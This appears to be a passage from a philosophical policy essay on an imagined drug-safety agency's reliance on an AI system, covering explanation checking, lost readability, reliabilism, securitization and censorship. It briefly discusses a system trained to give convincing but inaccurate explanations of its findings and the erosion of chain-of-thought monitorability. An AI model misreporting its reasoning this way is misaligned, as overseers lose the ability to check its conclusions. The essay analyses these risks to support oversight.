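The second part tests whether the system's explanations match its behavior, since an explanation can be plausible and wrong. Assessors use an explanation to predict the system's verdicts on new patients. Suppose the system flags only heavy drinkers over 65 who have a certain blood pattern, but its explanation mentions only age and drinking. If the new patients come equally from all eight combinations of the three features, the assessors' predictions will match the system's verdicts 87.5 percent of the time, and the explanation will look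 good. If the patients are all heavy drinkers over 65, half of them with the blood pattern, the predictions will match only half the time. The agency can find such cases without knowing about the blood pattern, by searching for patients who should get the same verdict according to the explanation but get different verdicts from the system.

When a finding fails, the agency can still ask hospitals for records or take a precaution that is easy to reverse. If many findings fail at once, it should go back to the previous version of the system and have assessors read more of the original reports until the problem is fixed. It should also publish the failure. CIOMS recommends that organizations acknowledge when they cannot explain how a model reaches its results, and discuss the implications.

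### Lost keys and bad translations

Suppose the agency encrypts its database and then loses the key. Nobody has altered the data and no outsider can read them, so integrity and confidentiality are intact. But the agency can't use the data, which security specialists call a failure of availability. In *Cybersecurity, Ethics and Collective Responsibility*, Miller counts unauthorized encryption as a breach of availability, alongside the destruction of data. Criminals who use ransomware encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key.

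A model may be intact and contain a finding that the assessors can't read. The agency can cheaply reduce this risk by keeping old versions of the model, the tools for examining them and a record of each version's findings. It should also avoid contracts that leave the supplier with the only tool that can read the system, because the supplier could then charge very high prices for access.

But people who lose a key find out as soon as they try to open a file. The agency may not notice that anything is missing, because the AI system keeps making recommendations from knowledge that nobody can inspect. There may also never have been a key, since nobody has ever had a readable version of the blood pattern.

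Translating an AI system's findings into ordinary language adds a problem of integrity. Decrypting a file with the right key recovers the original data exactly, and common encryption methods give an error if the key is wrong or somebody has changed the file. A translation can be fluent and wrong without producing an error. If the agency merely required an explanation for every finding, it would always get one, and training might teach the system to write explanations that assessors find convincing. Comparing explanations with the system's behavior helps, but assessors can't check a translation directly against an original that nobody can read.

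### The case for protecting it in advance

The argument for the requirement has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Important decisions rest on knowledge that AI systems hold.
2. Using this knowledge responsibly requires that somebody can check it.
3. Competition, optimization or hostile action can make checking impossible.
4. This loss may be hard to notice or reverse.
5. Institutions should therefore protect the ability to check before they lose it.

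Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI software from the company BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) explains that the software could display the grounds for this suggestion as a graph linking the drug to proteins that help viruses enter cells. Randomized trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients. After that, doctors who prescribed it relied on the trials and no longer needed the software's knowledge.

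The premise therefore matters most when the knowledge remains only in an AI system. Real drug-safety agencies have mostly not reached that point, although the imagined one is close. An institution could find out how dependent it has become by switching its system off for a week and seeing which current decisions its staff could still defend.

There is good reason to think optimization can make a system harder to read. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), one of several recent papers on the problem, describes the readability of models' written reasoning as a matter of good luck and lists several features of training that could erode it. Competition could have a similar effect if systems that reason without writing anything down turn out to be faster and cheaper. CIOMS's *Working groups* page warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial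 targets could eliminate the value people add.

The evidence about hostile action is weaker. Attackers usually want to change what a system concludes, and making its knowledge unreadable is a less direct way to do that. Still, an insider might stop the system from recording which reports a finding came from, or a manufacturer might prefer a system whose conclusions its critics cannot examine.

The more often the agency checks explanations, the sooner it is likely to notice a loss. Suppose one explanation in ten starts to misdescribe the finding behind it. If assessors check five explanations a month and recognize every bad one, they have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 79 percent chance within three months. If only one explanation in a hundred is bad, the chance within three months is 14 percent.

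The claim that losses are hard to reverse is more convincing for records and staff than for models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes further training to make models' written reasoning easier to monitor, so developers may be able to repair a model that has become harder to read. But repairing the model in June won't recover the grounds for a decision it influenced in January unless somebody kept the January version, and it won't bring back assessors who have left.

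The conclusion also depends on cost. Suppose keeping old versions and records costs $200,000 a year, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of a loss that would cost $50 million in injuries and repeated investigations. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so keeping them is worthwhile if it prevents even a quarter of that. The same reasoning would not justify rejecting an unreadable system that prevented $5 million in injuries a year. The argument strongly supports cheap precautions, but it supports expensive ones only where a loss would be severe and permanent.

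### Is a reliable source enough?

A process reliabilist would challenge the claim that responsible use requires checking. If biologists can believe AlphaFold 2's predictions because of its track record, assessors could believe their system's findings for the same reason, even if no one can explain them.

Durán defends a version of this view called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and that they can establish this without tracing its inner workings. The evidence can come from the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it and the judgment of a wider research community. People trust microscopes in much the same way, because manufacturers build them using the laws of optics, trained people use them, and other scientists can reject a doubtful observation.

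On this view, accuracy is not enough. Durán discusses a 2016 program that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It ranked a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal 95.4 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this still gave nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of his face. Looking inside the program would not have provided a reason either, since it would only have shown which facial measurements produced the verdict.

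This example counts against the view that transparency is sufficient, but it also shows why a reliabilist needs some representability. People could object to the program because they knew it was supposed to detect criminals, and they knew enough about crime and faces to doubt that it could. They could not have made this objection if it had sorted people into an unexplained "type A" and "type B". Durán's approach does not require a readable mechanism, but experts still need a readable claim before they can use their knowledge to judge it.

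In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that reliability belongs to the person and the system together, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person but not for another. Their main example is a robot that helps police search places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the robot's limits would be more cautious. The robot's radiation map covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this might walk into a contaminated room that looks safe.

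Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard for reliability should rise with the stakes. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect what a person should do but not what she knows. The agency need not settle this, because it can set its threshold for acting directly. If withdrawing a warning brings a benefit G when the drug is safe and causes a loss L when it is not, and p is the probability that the drug is safe, the agency should withdraw the warning only if:

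p > L / (L + G)

If wrongly withdrawing a drug warning does 50 times as much harm as rightly withdrawing it does good, the probability that the drug is safe must be above 98 percent to justify withdrawal. A system that is right 95 percent of the time when it calls a drug safe could justify reviewing the warning but not withdrawing it.

Most users cannot judge a system's reliability, so Schmidt and Blatt recommend independent certifiers. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which describes the system's main parts, how they interact, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Certifiers need this to know what kinds of error to look for. Schmidt and Blatt accept that people can sometimes rely on a system nobody can fully explain, but doubt that this is acceptable in every sensitive use. They also note that an attack can undermine the usual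 signs of reliability, including a good track record.

A weaker form of the premise still holds. Somebody accountable must be able to check whether the system is reliable for the kind of claim it produces, but not everyone who uses an answer has to understand it.

There is also a moral objection to relying on a track record. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that in some high-stakes fields, reliability does not morally justify a decision. Suppose a patient loses access to the only drug that controls her seizures. Telling her that the system is usually right gives her nothing to dispute. If the agency can show her which patients were injured and how they resembled her, she or her doctor might point out a difference that the agency missed. A reliabilist could accept this and say that it concerns fairness, not knowledge. That seems right, but a public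 agency has to be fair as well as accurate.

### Useful findings that nobody can explain

A strict version of the requirement would discard valuable knowledge. Suppose the system produces 30 findings a year that nobody can explain, and 24 of them are right. Acting on a right one prevents 50 injuries. Acting on a wrong one causes 20, because patients stop taking a medicine they need. An agency that acted on all 30 would prevent 1,200 injuries and cause 120, so refusing to act on findings it could not explain would result in 1,080 more injuries a year.

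The agency may do better still by testing the findings on hospital records first. If the test rejects five of the six wrong findings and only one of the 24 right ones, the net benefit rises to 1,130, provided the test doesn't cause a harmful delay.

This is why a failed finding should remain available as a lead. But exceptions could gradually become routine. If the agency treated unexplained findings like explained ones, its supplier would have little reason to pay for explanations. The agency could limit each exception to one year, then require its staff to explain the finding, confirm it on new patients or publish their reasons for extending the exception.

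### Security without an attacker

Another objection is that security involves an adversary, whereas a system can become unreadable without anyone intending harm. Miller makes the usual distinction between safety and security, but treats culpable negligence as a security issue even when the harm was unintended. By this standard, if the agency's exercises failed for a year and its managers did nothing, the resulting errors would be a security issue. If a software update unexpectedly made explanations worse and staff responded promptly, that would be a safety issue.

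Many protections serve both purposes. A backup is useful after a fire as well as a theft. The agency could keep old versions of its model, run its exercises and train its staff without calling any of this security. The label matters more in politics, because governments often claim wider powers when they say security is at stake.

### How a security goal could lead to censorship

The Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, studies how an issue comes to count as a security threat, a process they call securitization. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that powerful actors such as governments present something as a threat to survival to legitimize extraordinary measures beyond the usual legal and political limits. On this view, calling something a security problem can change what people will allow a government to do about it.

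Suppose patients start to doubt a vaccine, and the health minister announces that false beliefs about medicine threaten the nation's survival. If parliament and the public accept this, the minister might gain the power to order posts removed without going to court. The posts have not changed, but measures that would have seemed outrageous a month earlier now seem necessary. Jackson, in *The securitisation of foreign disinformation*, applies securitization theory to Canada's response to Russian disinformation during the war in Ukraine, and Ünver and Kurnaz (2022), in *Securitization of Disinformation in NATO's Lexicon*, use it to examine NATO's language.

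Disinformation is an especially elastic target. *The Problem of Disinformation* (2024) points out that the usual definition combines three separate judgments: that a claim is false, that people are coordinating to spread it, and that believing it could cause harm. The paper adds that studies rarely apply all of these criteria. The difference is easy to see in messages about a drug:

| Message | False? | Coordinated? | Could cause harm? |
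|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reports from a rival manufacturer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor's sincere but mistaken post | Yes | No | Yes |
| An accurate news story that leads patients to stop a medicine they need | No | No | Yes |

A censor who considered only harm could suppress all three, including the accurate story.

*The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (Buzzell, 2023) examines how democracies should defend themselves against information warfare. Buzzell says the idea of security raises the questions of whose security and from what, and warns that a broad answer risks authoritarianism. A narrow answer also has drawbacks, because many attacks come through ordinary media and spread too fast for traditional security agencies to handle.

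Several of Buzzell's examples are official efforts that backfired. During the pandemic, at least two large platforms for a time removed all content that questioned the official account of COVID-19's origin. This hindered reasonable inquiry and gave people who suspected censorship real evidence of it. In 2022, the US government announced a Disinformation Governance Board to advise its agencies, then suspended it within weeks amid harassment of its director and accusations of partisanship. In 2023, Canada's intelligence service warned the public about Russian disinformation with posts in the style of Soviet posters, and many people saw the warning as propaganda.

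Buzzell calls an approach shallow if it removes particular content but leaves the rest of the information system as it is. A deep approach would identify and change what makes the system vulnerable, even if this required more interference with the companies that run it. Buzzell takes the distinction from environmental philosophy, where shallow policy means limiting the pollution from a factory and deep policy means asking why the economy needs so many such factories.

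To decide what deserves protection, Buzzell adapts Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a hinge, an assumption that has to stay fixed while people investigate something else. For example, a person who looks up a drug online has to assume that the website she sees is the one its authors published. She could check this occasionally, but she couldn't get far if she doubted it every time. Assessors in the drug-safety agency similarly have to assume that the database shows the reports that arrived and that the system's explanations describe its actual findings. If either assumption were false, it would undermine their conclusions about hundreds of drugs, so both deserve more protection than any single conclusion.

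This fits well with treating representability as a goal, because the requirement imposes duties on the agency and its suppliers without giving anyone power over what patients, doctors or journalists say. It could also expose censorship that is otherwise hard to detect. Buzzell notes that developers train models to refuse certain requests, through a process that outsiders can rarely examine. A government could ask a supplier to train its model never to mention a drug's suspected side effect, and there would be no deleted post for anyone to notice. Assessors who could compare the model's answers with the underlying reports might notice the omission.

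Buzzell argues against shallow measures mostly with examples of failure, which don't show how often such measures succeed. Deep measures also carry risks. Buzzell's suggestions include public bodies to oversee private platforms and a trusted, nonpartisan government voice. A government that wanted to silence its critics could do more damage with these than by deleting individual posts. Buzzell recognizes the danger and leaves open the research question of how to give the public a say without introducing authoritarian control. People also agree less about what makes an information system healthy than about what makes air healthy, so it would be harder to tell whether a reform had worked.

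### Protecting ways of checking instead of conclusions

A common reply to the fear of censorship is that institutions should protect people's means of checking claims, such as original reports and the right to challenge a decision, and leave the conclusions open. This approach avoids the problem in Kripke's argument for ignoring evidence, but in several situations it does not keep the agency neutral.

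Any decision about which tests and checkers to protect is a judgment about what is true. If the agency accepts only laboratories that use its preferred test for liver damage, it will exclude a scientist who has good evidence that the test misses some injuries. Certifiers can also come to depend on the companies they examine. Schmidt and Blatt say that trusting certifiers is unlikely to be reasonable unless outside scrutiny can reveal misconduct. This is one reason they link certification to free speech.

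An attacker can also overwhelm a system that is open to challenge. Ten assessors who each work 220 days a year and spend two days on each challenge can review 1,100 a year, but a manufacturer with an AI system could easily submit 5,000. The agency then has to choose which ones to read, and almost any rule will favor some claims over others. For instance, putting challenges from established hospitals first would disadvantage patients with a new complaint. The agency could reserve some of its time for challenges chosen at random and publish its rules for choosing the rest.

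Openness can conflict with confidentiality too. If the agency publishes exactly how its system detects forged reports, forgers will learn what to avoid. Outsiders may need patients' records to check a finding, but CIOMS warns that language models could make it possible to identify the people in such records. Independent reviewers could see the records and methods under a duty of confidentiality, but everyone else would then have to trust the reviewers.

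Finally, the agency sometimes has to defend a conclusion, because it must decide whether a drug's packet carries a warning while people still dispute the drug's safety. It should keep a well-supported warning in place and act against anyone who forges an agency notice withdrawing it. Stopping this impersonation does not prevent anyone from arguing that the drug is safe.

These problems are reasons to limit the agency's powers, but not to stop protecting the means of checking. Measures taken under the requirement should go through ordinary law, expire unless renewed, and be open to appeal before a body the agency does not control. An emergency might justify pausing the AI system for a week, but not preventing a doctor from saying that the agency is wrong.

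### Weaker requirements

The agency might get most of the benefit from a less demanding requirement, such as independent verification. Somebody would have to confirm each finding using evidence the system did not supply, whether or not anyone understood the finding. CIOMS already describes formal evaluation on independent data as part of handling a signal, so this would change little for findings of harm. It would also avoid disputes about what counts as a good explanation.

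The main difficulty is rare harms. If none of n patients suffers an injury, the agency can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below about 3/n. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 patients with no injuries, which is impossible for a disease that affects 2,000 people in the country. Verification also covers only the claims somebody tests, so it would miss a danger that the system never reported. And a finding confirmed at one hospital might fail at another if the first hospital's testing machine produced the blood pattern.

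The agency could instead require readable grounds only for high-stakes decisions. This resembles CIOMS's risk-based approach, in which oversight depends on whether an error would seriously harm people and whether the system acts without a human check. It would save a great deal of work, because people don't need a full explanation of how software translated a routine letter.

But a small decision can determine what information people have when they make a large one. Suppose software that removes duplicate reports wrongly merges 30 cases of liver failure into five. Each merger looks routine, but the assessors never see the cluster that would have prompted a warning. The agency should therefore judge a tool's stakes by the decisions it can influence, and apply the stricter standard to software that filters, merges or ranks reports.

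A third option is to make sure that enough people can still do the work without AI. They could notice problems nobody had anticipated, recognize bad explanations, and keep the agency running if it had to switch the system off. RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* highlights CIOMS's expectation that organizations will instead rely less on teams of drug-safety professionals. Retaining this expertise is also costly, and experts who have no concept of the blood pattern would be no more likely to find it in ten thousand reports than they were before the agency had an AI system.

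These options complement one another. The agency should verify findings independently wherever it can and keep enough expertise to work without the system. It should require readable claims and grounds for high-stakes decisions and for the tools that inform them. Requiring people to fully understand every finding would usually not be worthwhile, because the other measures catch many of the same errors.

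The exception is a decision that the agency can neither test beforehand nor easily reverse. Suppose the system recommends permanently withdrawing the only treatment for a disease that affects 2,000 people. Nobody can explain the recommendation, and there are too few patients to confirm the danger. The agency then has good reason to wait for an explanation. Meanwhile, it could tell patients and their doctors about the unexplained finding and offer regular liver tests, so that patients could stop the treatment at the first sign of harm.
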